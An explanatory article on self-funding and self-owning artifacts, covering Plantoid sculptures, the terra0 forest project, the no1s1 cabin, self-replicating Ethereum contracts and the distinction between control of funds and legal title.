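# Self-funding and self-owning artifacts: smart-contract sculptures, AI agents with wallets and ownerless companies

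## What it means for an artifact to fund or own itself

A self-funding artifact is a machine or program that covers its running costs from its own income, with no sponsor to make up a shortfall. A self-owning artifact has no outside owner. Since the early 2010s, programmers, artists and lawyers have tried to make such artifacts. Their attempts include sculptures that collect cryptocurrency to pay for more sculptures (the Plantoid is an early example), programs that rent the servers they run on, AI agents with payment accounts, and companies without members that could hold property for software. Most of these projects use cryptocurrency because any program that can store a secret number can hold bitcoins, whereas banks open accounts for people and organisations.

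Living things must act to keep existing, a condition that some theories of agency call precariousness. Self-funding artifacts interest philosophers because a program that must earn money to keep its server seems to share this condition, though a program that runs out of money may not be in the same position as a starving animal.

### Control, income and title

Writing on this subject often combines claims about control, income and legal ownership: the software can sign payments, the artifact earns enough to cover its running costs, and no person holds title to the artifact or its money. Any of these can be true while the other two are false. A vending machine, for example, can cover its running costs even though it can't sign payments and someone owns it.

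A vending machine on a railway platform is self-funding if its crisp sales cover the cost of its stock, electricity and pitch, with a little left over each month. But the firm that operates it still owns the machine and the money inside, and an employee empties the cash box and pays the bills.

Now suppose the firm puts a small computer in the cabinet and programs it to accept cryptocurrency and pay the supplier whenever stock runs low. The firm then moves the machine to a platform where few trains stop, so it takes in 200 dollars a month and costs 300 to run. The firm covers the missing 100 dollars every month and still owns the machine. The machine's software controls money, but the machine neither funds nor owns itself.

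A machine can also be free of outside owners without controlling its money or supporting itself. Suppose the firm transfers the machine to a company with no members, which some lawyers think existing company law allows. Nobody outside the company then owns the machine, but a hired bookkeeper still makes all the payments from a bank account, and a well-wisher covers the losses.

A machine that has the only copy of its keys and makes a profit year after year can look very much as if it owns itself, even when a firm is named on its purchase contract and can shut it down. A thief who copies the machine's key can also spend its money without having any title to it. "Self-owning" therefore needs a qualifier, because control and legal title can belong to different parties. An artifact is self-owning in the sense of control when nobody else can spend or redirect its assets. If the firm keeps a spare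 copy of the key, the machine can sign payments but is not self-owning even in that sense. Self-ownership in the legal sense depends only on title.

The income claim is the easiest to make exact. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write it as an inequality for AI agents:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\mathrm{op}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and $C_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the operating cost over the same period. That cost includes five parts: calls to the AI model, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. The choice of period matters because a program can break even over a year and still run out of money in a bad week unless it keeps a reserve. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent running on a single host stops when someone shuts that host down,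 however much money the agent has.

Writers on the subject easily go from saying that an artifact controls money to saying that it owns the money or itself. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* describes the program in Daniel Suarez's 2006 thriller *Daemon*, which keeps running after its millionaire creator dies, as having "essentially owned itself" because it had access to his wealth through shell corporations. That access gave the program control, but shell corporations usually have owners, and the money was a legacy, so the description doesn't show that the program earned any income. Similarly, Primavera De Filippi, the legal scholar who presented the Plantoid at a Harvard and MIT event, said that the plant "effectively owns the cryptofunds" and that the law cannot affect this, according to Joho the Blog's liveblog of her talk. When someone asked whether she owned the Plantoid,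 she answered more carefully that she owned the physical object, but neither the code nor the smart contract.

Shawn Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) distinguishes more clearly between controlling wealth and legally owning it. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, observed that automated trading programs already moved large sums, but nobody thought of them as owning anything because they worked on accounts registered to people or companies. Bitcoin removed the need for a registered account. Software that manages a network of vending machines (also his example) could now control wealth "in a functionally meaningful sense, in its own right". He did not conclude that this gave the software legal title. His abstract separates "factually autonomous" systems from "legally autonomous" entities, and proposes the memberless company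 as a legal structure for the former.

### Keys, contracts and agents

A *private key* is a secret number. Whoever has it can produce the digital signatures that move money out of a particular cryptocurrency address. A *wallet* is the software that stores the key and signs with it. The network checks the signature but not the signer's identity, so a program can use a wallet as well as a person can. This also makes theft easy, because a copy of the key works exactly like the original.

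A *blockchain* is a record of transactions maintained by many computers. Each computer executes the same transactions, groups them into blocks and adds the blocks in an agreed order, so that no bank has to certify who has paid whom. If competing sequences of blocks arise in Bitcoin, the computers accept the one that took the most computing work to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that blockchains do not keep anything confidential by default. This seriously restricts a self-funding program, because a private key stored on a public blockchain would be visible to everybody.

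*Smart contracts* avoid this difficulty because they can hold funds without a private key. A smart contract is a program that the computers of a blockchain store and execute, and the network releases the contract's money only when the conditions in the code are met. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who had proposed the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a client who locks 500 dollars in a contract to pay for a website. If the client approves the finished site, the contract pays the developer. If they disagree, a judge named in the contract decides after seven days. Buterin reserved the term for arrangements with a fixed number of parties, but it now covers any program on a blockchain.

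Running a smart contract costs money. A *transaction fee*, which Ethereum users call gas, pays the network's computers for their work, and the DAO Wiki therefore describes ether, Ethereum's currency, as a fuel. A smart contract on Ethereum does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction and pays the fee, so even a contract with a large balance can sit idle for years.

A *DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, manages its funds and decisions at least partly through smart contracts. For instance, members may vote on spending, and a contract then counts the votes and makes the payment. DAOs vary widely in how much their members decide and how much is automated.

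*Language-model agents* came later. A large language model produces text in response to text. An agent program calls such a model repeatedly, each time giving it a goal and the latest results, then carrying out the action it proposes with a tool such as a web browser or a wallet. These agents can browse, write and run code, and buy services, which makes them far more versatile than a smart contract. However, they usually run on ordinary computers, whose operators can read what is in memory, including a private key.

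The usual remedy is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep code and keys hidden even from the machine's operator. The idea of using such hardware for self-funding programs is older than language-model agents. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* describes how a program could start a copy of itself on a stranger's server. The copy arrives without any money. It enters the protected area, generates a private key there, and encrypts the key so that it is usable only while the processor is in the same state. The chip then sends the parent program a proof of which code created the key, and the parent transfers some starting funds only after checking this proof. The operator sees encrypted data throughout. The procedure depends on the chip being hard to tamper with, and according to the wiki, the protection should discourage fraud when the sums are not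 extremely large.

### From file servers to self-owning cars

The idea of self-funding software came before the money that would make it practical. In *autonomous agents*, posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list, the cryptographer Adam Back (1998) imagined a market where programs would pay for the processing time, bandwidth and disk space they used. Services such as anonymous remailers would become agents "which must fund their own distribution", and could send profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. Back also noted that an agent might support itself by breaking into other people's machines.

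Bitcoin, launched in 2009, provided a currency that programs could hold. The Bitcoin Wiki credits the first description of Bitcoin-using agents to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. Gregory Maxwell took up the idea in the same discussion and developed it in his essay *StorJ* (December 2011), which describes a program that runs a file-storage service. A customer pays enough bitcoin for at least 24 hours of hosting and one download, and each day of storage and each byte of traffic reduces the balance. Downloads stop when the balance goes negative, and if it stays negative too long, the program deletes the file. The program uses its revenue to rent space from another hosting company and install a second instance there.

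Maxwell knew that no program of the time could work out how to sign up with an unfamiliar host, so he proposed that the program buy this knowledge by inviting people to submit installation scripts. Because the program could not distinguish a good script from a fraudulent one, each bidder would have to deposit more than the full cost of the new instance. The existing instance would test the new one, send it customers and take a share of its profits. If the new instance failed to pay or customers complained, the existing one would shut it down and keep the deposit. If it did well, the bidder would get the investment back with interest and the new instance would receive control of itself.

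Maxwell's essay also covers legal title, as a separate step. He suggested that instances of the program could order the paperwork for a corporation through web forms, so that the corporation could legally own their assets. Users would "technically" own the later corporations, under charters that left them little authority. The program would therefore nearly own itself in the sense of control, while humans still held the shares. He thought the result would be "the first digital lifeform deserving of the name".

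Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, applied the idea to physical machines. He spoke about it in London in 2012 (*Mike Hearn discusses autonomous agents at Turing Festival 2013*, 2014) and at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013 (Duivestein, *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*, 2014). His best-known example is the driverless taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* he describes taxis that bid for passengers in an online market, keep their profits low, and pay for fuel, insurance and repairs. They would hire programmers to improve their software and test each update on half of their trips before deciding whether to keep it. Cars with a surplus would pool it to order a new car from a factory, and the new car would pay its "parents" a share of its earnings until it had repaid this "birth loan". When demand fell, a car could park and switch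 itself off for a while. A car that permanently ran out of fuel would be bankrupt and available for salvage.

Hearn called this a thought experiment and was not trying to build it. David Bailey, a car industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he could not see it happening, because large fleets buy and operate more cheaply and would out-compete single cars. His objection is to the claim about income, not the technology, since a car that holds its own keys may still lose its customers.

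In the autumn of 2013 the discussion moved from machines to firms. In *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, Stan Larimer (2018) recalls that Dan Larimer coined the name "decentralized autonomous corporation" that September, although the *Internet Policy Review* entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* states that enthusiasts used it informally in forums and chats before it caught on in 2013. Buterin's first article on the subject followed within two weeks. Industrial machinery had replaced workers but not managers, and in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether software could instead take over management and hire people for the tasks that need them.

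Buterin then considered who would run the code. If the corporation is a program on one computer, the owner of that computer can switch it off, or change a few lines and send himself all the money. Spreading the program over many computers helps, but they cannot all have access to the private key. He considered an address that needs signatures from 501 of 1,000 computers, but rejected it because the signatures alone would take up about 35 kilobytes, and standard Bitcoin software refused transactions with scripts above 10,000 bytes. He preferred a cryptographic method that splits the key into 1,000 shares, any 501 of which are enough to sign, without any computer ever holding the whole key. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of participants, so he put the practical limit at roughly 1,000 participants.

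A sequel, Buterin's *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), states that a program that can compute and hold capital can in theory survive with nothing more, provided it creates sellable value fast enough to meet its own resource demands. Most of the article explains why this is harder in practice. The program cannot check a fact such as the temperature in Berlin by itself. The online services it depends on will change or close. An attacker could pose as several thousand participating computers, gain a majority of the key shares and empty the wallet. Buterin saw human help as the only answer to changes that no programmer had foreseen.

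Buterin's terminology guide of May 2014 sorts the resulting systems by how much human help they need. An autonomous agent needs no particular human being, and nobody has to know that it exists. Computer viruses already qualify, and a cloud service that uses its profits to rent servers would be a more benign example. A DAO has its own capital and makes decisions "in some fashion" by itself, but depends on people for much of the work. It is hard to distinguish from an organization whose members simply vote by computer, since a majority can collude to take over either one. Buterin proposed that such collusion counts as a bug in a DAO but is intended behavior in an ordinary decentralized organization.

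Bitcoin is hard to classify. In 2013 one version of its software accepted a block that another rejected, and the record split in two. The operators of the mining pools, which combine much of the network's computing power, agreed in a chat room to back the branch that most users' software accepted. Six hours later that branch had overtaken the other. By Buterin's criterion this was a deliberate majority takeover that the community regarded as legitimate, and he settled on calling Bitcoin a DAO "with an imperfection in its implementation of autonomy".

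## Plantoid and other physical works with their own treasury

Primavera De Filippi wanted a DAO that gallery visitors could walk up to. In *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, a 2026 interview with Meier, she said she started work on the Plantoid in 2014, before Ethereum was running, because people thought the legal questions she had begun to study were science fiction. A Plantoid is a flower welded from scrap metal, with lights, moving parts and a cryptocurrency account. When a visitor pays into the account, the flower moves and lights up. Once the account holds enough, the money goes to an artist who makes another flower.

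Artists had automated parts of the art business before the Plantoid. In a 2015 review, Furtherfield, a London arts organisation, compared it with Caleb Larsen's *A Tool To Deceive And Slaughter* (2009), which manages its own sale, and Bitnik's *Random Darknet Shopper* (2014), which orders goods for delivery to a gallery. The Plantoid adds a fund for making more works and rules for spending it.

De Filippi's collective, Okhaos, made the first Plantoid out of scrap from an abandoned train yard and showed it at the Ars Electronica festival in 2015, according to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*.

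### How one sculpture pays for the next

De Filippi explains the procedure in her chapter of a 2017 anthology, which opens with Catlow's *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain Introduction*. She calls the procedure's three phases capitalization, mating and hiring.

During capitalization, visitors send donations to the sculpture's Bitcoin wallet. Each donation sets off music, movement or a change of colour and gives the donor a say in decisions about the next sculpture. The money stays in the wallet until the balance reaches a threshold, which varies with the Plantoid's form and size. The project's early website, quoted by Furtherfield, gives 1,000 dollars as an example.

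The mating phase begins when donations reach the threshold. The software opens a call for bids, and artists, designers, welders and programmers propose how they would make the next Plantoid with the money available. Software can't judge the artistic merit of a proposal, so the donors choose. Each proposal has its own Bitcoin address, and donors vote by sending a very small payment to the address of the proposal they prefer. The contract weights each vote by the amount the donor has given. For example, sixty visitors who gave 10 dollars each can together outvote one who gave 400 dollars, but if only half of them vote, the large donor wins by 400 to 300.

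In the hiring phase, the contract sends the whole balance to the winner, who builds the new sculpture and sets the rules of its software. The new sculpture has its own wallet and contract, and the cycle can start again.

The early project was less open than this. According to the collective's website, as quoted by CoinDesk, the contract would commission people whom "Okhaos has found". The artists therefore intended to pick the candidates themselves, at least at the start, and donors would have had a say only in choosing among them.

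The winner also gets the money before producing anything that can be inspected. De Filippi does not describe an approval step like the client's in Buterin's website contract. She told Meier that nobody knows what would happen if a winner took the money and delivered nothing, because it is unclear who the parties to the agreement are and who could sue on whose behalf.

### Inherited rules and payments to ancestors

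Each contract contains rules for the next generation, which De Filippi calls the Plantoid's DNA. A contract can prescribe the form, size or materials of the offspring. It can also require dividends for the donors, a percentage for a charity, or a payment to the original artist for every new Plantoid. Other rules set who may vote on which decisions, including where the sculpture will stand. Bidders must follow all the inherited rules but can add new ones.

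The contract can easily enforce rules about money because it makes the payments, but it can't check what a sculpture is made of. Only the voters can tell whether a proposal keeps to the prescribed materials, and De Filippi's procedure has no later vote on the finished piece.

Published accounts of the payments to ancestors differ. According to CoinDesk, artists receive part of the tips given to their own Plantoid and a cut from all its descendants. Bitcoin Magazine's *Plantoids* reports that part of a Plantoid's income goes back to its ancestors and calls this "a sort of 'pyramid scheme'". According to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by De Filippi, the payment is made when a Plantoid reproduces, with a small cut going to the parent design and some money to the new designer. None of these accounts gives a percentage. A larger share makes reproduction more expensive. If a contract pays out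 a fraction $s$ of every donation, donors have to give $T/(1-s)$ for the wallet to retain the threshold $T$. With a threshold of 1,000 dollars and a share of 10 percent, they have to give about 1,111 dollars.

The share is meant to reverse the usual incentive of copyright, under which artists earn money by restricting copies. The designer of a Plantoid would earn money whenever somebody made another one from the same line, and so would have reason to make the design as visible and attractive as possible. De Filippi told Verbist (2017), in *Primavera De Filippi*, that people could fund an artwork directly in this way, and the artwork would then select and hire artists.

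### From bitcoin tips to tradable seeds

The first version kept its money on the Bitcoin blockchain and its rules on Ethereum. Furtherfield pointed out in its review that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage Bitcoin balances. Because the contract could not sign for the bitcoins, a person, or a computer in someone's care, had to hold the private key and carry out the result of the vote. Someone also had to relay the votes to the contract, since they arrived as Bitcoin payments, which an Ethereum contract can't see. The first treasury was therefore probably not self-owning, even in the sense of control. Furtherfield suggested using Ethereum's own currency instead.

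The later Plantoids run on Ethereum, and donors now receive a "seed" that they can sell. The seed is a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record that identifies a particular item and its current holder, and it comes with a digital artwork. Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* describes a sculpture from 2023 that generates animated poetry when somebody donates to it. The buyer of Sotheby's *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*, a lot in a 2024 auction, was to answer the question "What is the future you are dreaming of?", and generative AI would turn the answer into a video.

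Sotheby's estimated the seed at 7,000 to 10,000 dollars. The low estimate is seven times the example threshold on the early website, but the lot description does not specify how much of the proceeds would go to the sculpture's contract.

Seeds have also given the Plantoids a second source of income. De Filippi told Meier that the Plantoid receives a royalty whenever a holder sells a seed, so its balance grows faster the more people speculate in seeds. This income depends on the market for NFTs, whereas the first version relied on tips from people who liked the flower.

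The right to vote used to belong to donors, in proportion to their gifts, but now belongs to everyone who holds a seed. A collector can therefore buy a say in the next commission from an earlier donor without donating to the sculpture. Voting by seed is open to two objections that De Filippi raises against other blockchain projects in the same interview: that people can buy influence in the form of tokens, and that the projects cannot tell when one person is using several identities.

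### At least sixteen sculptures, and who commissioned them

If De Filippi numbered her Plantoids in order, there were at least sixteen by the end of 2023. In 2019 a Zürich gallery showed the fifth, listed as *Plantoïd #5* in Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi*. Gazelli Art House in London has offered the fourteenth, and its *Plantoid16* dates the sixteenth to 2023.

How the Plantoids came about is much less clear. Museum of Crypto Art's *Primavera De Filippi creates the First Spore of her Plantoid* reports that the first "spore" was made in a workshop at the Stadtwerkstatt, an arts centre in Linz. The workshop announcement, STWST's *plantoid by primavera de filippi, david bovill, vincent roundaut, sara renaud*, names De Filippi and three others: the founder of a project called Liquid Democracy, an artist who works with electronics, and a metalworker. In the summer of 2017, the Furtherfield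 Gallery exhibited two Plantoids as mother and daughter. It is unclear from the caption in the anthology whether the mother's donors had paid for the daughter or voted on her design.

If the procedure had produced every sculpture after the first at the example threshold of 1,000 dollars, donors would have had to give about 15,000 dollars in total. A month after the first Plantoid's debut, CoinDesk reported that it had received 0.0105 bitcoins in online tips, worth 3.38 dollars, or about a third of one percent of that threshold. This early figure is weak evidence of what the series earned later. De Filippi gives no total in her 2026 interview, and neither do the galleries.

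She now classes the Plantoid as protocol art, in which the artist writes rules and somebody else produces the work from them, making the two co-authors. But she told Meier that she often still makes the Plantoids herself. The Gazelli listings also name her as the artist and mention no competition or winning bid. There is good evidence for a commissioning rule and for at least sixteen numbered sculptures, but none of these accounts identifies a sculpture that went through the whole procedure, from donations to vote to payment.

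This also weakens De Filippi's prediction that Plantoids will evolve in a Darwinian way. She expects designs that appeal to donors to raise more money and so have more offspring, but this requires donations to determine which designs get copied. If De Filippi builds the next sculpture herself regardless of how much the last one collected, she is selecting the designs, as a breeder does.

### What the treasury leaves to other people

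A sculpture with motors and lights needs electricity and, eventually, repairs. The procedure sets aside no money for either, since the contract sends its entire balance to the next artist. Bitcoin Magazine writes that Plantoids also use donations to move to new locations, but none of De Filippi's phases includes a payment for transport.

De Filippi does the maintenance herself. The contract can stay on the blockchain indefinitely, but the online services that connect it to the sculpture keep shutting down or changing, and the AI sometimes breaks. In 2017 she had written that Plantoids "no longer need nor heed their creators". In 2026 she called herself their "ultimate caretaker" and said that such works are "never quite as autonomous as their creators would like them to be".

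In her talk at the Harvard and MIT event, which Joho the Blog recorded, De Filippi distinguished decisional from operational autonomy. A machine has decisional autonomy if it can make choices, as a driverless car does when it picks a route, and operational autonomy if nobody has to keep it running. The Plantoid's contract comes close to operational autonomy, since no single operator can stop it, but the sculpture and the software in between depend on her. The contract has little decisional autonomy, because it counts votes and compares a balance with a threshold, while people make all the choices that need judgement.

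Exhibiting a Plantoid also depends on people. Okhaos wanted the first one in a public place, where it could collect money, but when CoinDesk wrote about it, the sculpture was out of public view in Paris while its makers looked for a place. Under the rules, members of the DAO decide where a Plantoid goes, but their vote can't force a gallery to exhibit the sculpture or its owner to hand it over.

The metal has an owner, which contradicts much of what the project has published. According to the Linz announcement, Plantoids "are not bought or sold; nor can they be owned as objects", and De Filippi makes the same claim in her chapter. Yet Kate Vass Galerie lists *Plantoïd #5*, which it describes as a sculpture, as sold out. Gazelli Art House takes enquiries about Plantoid14 on one page and lists it in its shop on another, with the copyright assigned to the artist.

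De Filippi said she owned only the physical object, which would explain how a gallery can sell a Plantoid. The buyer acquires the sculpture but not the contract. She added that she would probably be liable if the sculpture fell on somebody, and that if it broke, she could build another and connect it to the same contract. The contract can therefore keep accepting money even if the sculpture's owner unplugs it, stores it or melts it down.

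#### "Self-owned" and "autopoietic"

The Linz announcement calls the Plantoid "self-owned". This is legally wrong because, as the announcement itself notes, the law does not grant personhood to things. If ownership means control, the term can be accurate for the money in a later Plantoid's contract, provided that the contract has no function that lets De Filippi or anyone else redirect the funds. The sculpture itself is not self-owned in either sense. It is also not self-funding, because its income pays for copies and other people pay its running costs.

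The announcement also calls the Plantoid an "autopoietic sculpture". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for systems that continually produce their own components. A living cell, for example, makes the membrane that encloses it and the enzymes that build the membrane. Autopoiesis doesn't require reproduction. A mule can't reproduce, but it is autopoietic because it heals its wounds and replaces its blood. The Plantoid has a procedure for getting another sculpture made, but it isn't autopoietic in Maturana and Varela's sense, because no rule in its contract buys a new motor if one in a petal burns out.

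A Plantoid reproduces more like a virus than a flower. A virus supplies instructions and relies on a host cell to assemble the copies, and a Plantoid relies on the artist who wins its commission to design, weld and program the whole offspring. Bitcoin Magazine defends comparing Plantoids to living things on the grounds that flowers need bees, but a bee only carries the pollen, and the flower grows the seed from its own tissue.

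A Plantoid can't die, which De Filippi told Meier was deliberate. If nobody gives it money, the only consequence is that it doesn't reproduce. CoinDesk was therefore wrong to write that the sculpture "relies on bitcoin to stay alive."

### terra0: a forest that would buy itself

When someone at De Filippi's talk asked whether the same could work with live plants, she mentioned an idea for a forest that would sell some of its trees to buy more land. This idea matches the project terra0. Its artists recall in CLOT Magazine's *terra0 enabling the forest to become an autonomous economic agent* that it began in 2015 and 2016 in Joachim Sauter's New Media class at the Berlin University of the Arts. Paul Seidler and Paul Kolling worked on it from early on, and Max Hampshire joined soon afterwards.

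A forest has an economic advantage over a metal flower because it grows something people will buy. terra0's white paper, *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (2016), proposes that smart contracts sell logging licences. A program would first use data about the forest to work out how much wood could be cut without reducing the tree population too much, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0* (2016). DFKI, a German AI research centre, mentions drones and satellites as sources for such data. Once the proceeds matched the forest's market value, the program would buy the forest from its owner. It could then save to buy neighbouring plots.

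The artists wrote that a forest has "an exactly computable productive force" and that the market value of its output "can be precisely calculated". Foresters estimate timber yields, but storms, beetles and changing wood prices make a precise figure unlikely. According to Outland's *Simon Denny & terra0*, a forest's complexity makes the white paper's proposals "extremely difficult to realize".

The purchase also depends on the owner's goodwill. Until the sale, the trees and the money from selling them belong to the landowner, unless the landowner agrees to let the contract keep the money. If a plot costs 100,000 euros and a sustainable cut brings in 2,000 euros a year after costs, the program would need fifty years to save the price. The owner would give up the land's income for those fifty years, then receive that same money as payment for the land. An owner might agree to this for the sake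 of an artwork, but hardly as an investment.

Published accounts conflict on whether terra0 ever reached the stage of buying land. DFKI states that the team bought a piece of land and sold it to the forest. Weird Economies' *The development of terra0* also uses the past tense, saying that the forest "bought itself", but it is describing how the framework would work. Hampshire told the Institute of Network Cultures in 2016 that terra0 was an art project with a speculative side, not a nature reserve. The artists told CLOT Magazine that their research had resulted in a "theoretical framework", and The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0* still describes a forest that owns its land as the collective's dream. DFKI most likely mistook the scenario for something that had happened.

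A sale to a forest would also have required the law to recognise the forest as a buyer. In German law, trees ordinarily belong to whoever owns the ground they grow in, and a forest can't be listed in the land register as its own owner. Legislators can create an exception, and in her talk De Filippi cited New Zealand, where the Whanganui river has legal personhood. A smart contract can't give a forest that status by accumulating the purchase price. A corporation is the obvious candidate for holding land on a tree's behalf, and one of terra0's later works, from 2022, is titled *A tree, a corporation, a person*.

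The pieces terra0 did build were much smaller. For *Premna Daemon* (2018), the artists fitted a living bonsai with a sensor for soil moisture and temperature, and a small computer monitored the tree's condition. According to LAS Art Foundation, visitors donated cryptocurrency, which a smart contract used to pay people who gave the tree water, light and food. This is closer to self-funding than the Plantoid, though on a tiny scale, because the money was spent on keeping the existing tree alive. But the income still consisted of gifts, and the tree would die if nobody watered it, even if its contract had funds.

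In *Flowertokens*, from the same year, terra0 planted 100 dahlias and turned each one into a digital artwork. More recently the collective started Autonomous Forest, which Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes as an experiment with tokens. Both projects connect blockchain records to real plants, which is much easier than giving plants title to land. A later project that revisits the 2016 plan is explicit that people have to care for the forest and speak up for it, according to the LAS Art Foundation. In the white paper, automated processes were to fill that role.

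### no1s1: a cabin owned by no one

In 2018, the Swiss think tank Dezentrum proposed a self-owning house called no1s1, pronounced "no one's one". The building would let itself to visitors, collect the rent and manage its own affairs through a DAO. Researchers at ETH Zürich then worked on a prototype, a meditation pod. In *no1s1*, Hunhevicz, Wang and colleagues (2021) coined the term "Decentralized Autonomous Space" for a DAO linked to a physical location. They argue that such a space can create and manage itself, and "ultimately self-own".

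Hongyang Wang, one of the researchers, spent many weeks finishing the wooden cabin in Dezentrum's basement studio and then presented it at ETH's Student Project House. The consulting firm Ernst & Young funded the work, and the online retailer Galaxus equipped the cabin, according to Galaxus' *From a quick browse to a blockchain house*. Such sponsorship is normal for research, but it meant that the cabin did not have to earn what it cost to build.

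EY paid for the cabin. Its *What happens when buildings own and manage themselves* says that people help program the smart contracts at first, but that "after deployment, humans step out" and leave the decisions to technology. De Filippi's experience with a much simpler object makes this hard to believe. A cabin with paying guests needs somebody to clean it and fix the lock. A contract could pay a cleaner, but a sensor or a person would have to confirm that the cleaner had come.

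ZHAW, a university of applied sciences in Zürich, studied the legal and organisational side from January 2022 to May 2024, with money from the canton. ZHAW's *no1s1* describes the project as the first study of a DAO that owns physical as well as digital assets. The project also produced a talk in New York in August 2024 on simulating a DAO, with no1s1 as the example, according to the ZHAW project blog. A simulation can test how a DAO would set prices or schedule repairs, but not whether it owns the building, which depends on what a court or a registry will accept.

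The prototype could avoid the hardest part of that question because a wooden cabin inside a university hall is a movable object, like a piece of furniture, and needs no land. A self-owning house, however, would have to own its plot or hold a registered right to build there, since Swiss law, like German law, ordinarily gives a building to the owner of the ground beneath it. For either, the DAO would need a legal form that the land registry recognises, such as a company.

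## Blockchain programs that pay to run and to copy themselves

An artifact that consists only of code avoids most of the Plantoid's difficulties. It needs no welder or gallery, and a single transaction can create a complete copy of it. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, researchers at the Japanese company Alternative Machine, wrote such a program in 2022. Their paper, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), describes smart contracts that sell pictures of themselves, save the proceeds and pay for their own copying. The researchers wanted to create an artificial agent that lives for itself and is not a tool for humans.

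### Pictures, savings and offspring

Each agent is a contract on Ethereum with its own address, balance and genome. The genome controls a drawing procedure adapted from Biomorph, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that draws a tree-like figure by repeatedly applying the same branching rule. The researchers also let the genome vary colour and line thickness. Repeated branching turns very little data into an elaborate picture, which helps because storing data on Ethereum is expensive. The contract computes the picture itself, whereas many NFTs only link to a file on another computer.

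An agent earns ether by selling NFTs of its figure. The big marketplaces, such as OpenSea, did not let a contract list its own goods automatically, so buyers call the agent's purchase function directly and send more than the price its code has set. The researchers built a website to make this easier, but buyers don't need it.

Once an agent has saved enough ether, it can copy itself with a mutated genome, so the offspring looks and behaves differently from its parent. Agents whose pictures sell at high prices can afford more offspring. Buyers therefore influence which agents reproduce, much as De Filippi hoped donors would for Plantoids. Here, though, the code ties reproduction to income, and no artist has to build the offspring.

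### A cheap way to copy a contract

Ethereum charges for every byte of code that a new contract adds to the blockchain, so a contract that copied its whole program into each child would pay heavily for each one.

Masumori and colleagues considered two ways of copying. In the first, a separate factory contract creates each new contract and copies the parent's variables into it, so the parent does not reproduce by itself. They chose the second, the minimal proxy, which is defined in the Ethereum standard EIP-1167. A minimal proxy contains little code beyond an instruction to forward every call to another contract. Ethereum then runs that contract's code on the proxy's own data, an operation called *delegatecall*. Many proxies can therefore share the same code while each keeps its own data and balance. When somebody buys a picture from a proxy, the shared code reads that agent's genome, and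 the payment goes into that agent's balance.

This was the cheapest method in the researchers' tests. Every agent, including the first, is a proxy that uses the selling and copying functions in a single "logic contract".

This saving limits how the agents can evolve. Mutations alter the genome but not the logic contract that the agents share, so no descendant can evolve a new way to earn money or to reproduce. This is a tight limit for a project that its makers call an experiment in open-ended evolution. Any fault in the logic contract is also common to all the agents, and anyone with the power to replace that contract could change the behaviour of every agent at once. Masumori and colleagues write that after deployment they are "not in control" of the agents and deal with them on an equal footing. That is true only if nobody kept the power to replace the contract, and the paper does not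 discuss whether anyone did.

### Somebody has to make the call

Since an Ethereum contract can't start a transaction itself, an agent with enough ether for ten children will have none if nobody calls it.

The researchers' solution is to pay the caller. Suppose a stranger notices that an agent has saved enough to reproduce. The stranger calls the agent's replication function and pays a transaction fee of, say, 4 dollars. The code checks the balance, creates the child and sends the stranger 5 dollars. The stranger makes a dollar and doesn't need to care about the agent. Anyone could write a bot that watches all the agents and calls each one when it is ready. A caller who comes too early gets no reward and loses the fee.

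Masumori and colleagues stress that the code determines what the contract does, while the caller only chooses when it runs. Callers competing for the reward will probably act soon after the agent has enough money, and if they do, their choice of timing hardly matters.

It matters more when fees change. If the reward is fixed at 5 dollars and a busy network pushes the fee up to 12 dollars, nobody has a reason to call until the fee falls below the reward. The contract could refund whatever the caller paid and add a dollar, but then callers would have no reason to keep the fee down. A caller colluding with the operator who collects the fee could offer a very high one and share the refund. A cap on refunds would stop this, but callers would again have no reason to call whenever fees exceeded the cap. The paper specifies only that the refund exceeds the caller's cost.

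A caller can also affect what a contract does by choosing when to call it. Contracts have no private source of randomness, so many use data from the current block instead. If the agents' mutations came from such data, a caller could predict how the next child would look and wait for a block that produced a figure worth collecting.

#### Doing nothing costs nothing

Masumori and colleagues compare ether to energy and write that an agent without any has "nothing left to do". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an animal uses energy even at rest, while a resting contract uses no ether. Its code and genome stay on the blockchain without further payment. An agent with an empty balance can still sell pictures, because the buyer pays the transaction fee, but like a Plantoid, it can't reproduce until it receives more money.

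### 225 agents on a test network

The researchers tried the system in 2022 on Rinkeby, a test version of Ethereum whose ether had no monetary value. The paper's family tree shows 225 agents, of which 224 are copies if they all descend from one original.

This is good evidence that the copying works, but no evidence that the agents could earn enough to cover their running costs, because buyers on a test network spend nothing of value. The paper does not report how many NFTs the agents sold, who bought them or who made the calls that triggered the copying. The researchers may have done most of the buying and calling themselves.

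They announced that they would put a final version on Ethereum's main network in time for the 2022 artificial-life conference for which they wrote the paper. It is unclear whether they did. In the text they posted in 2024, they still describe the launch as a future event. They also describe Ethereum's switch to a way of agreeing on blocks that uses less energy as complete. That switch happened in September 2022, so they probably wrote at least part of the text after it, but they don't mention having launched the final version.

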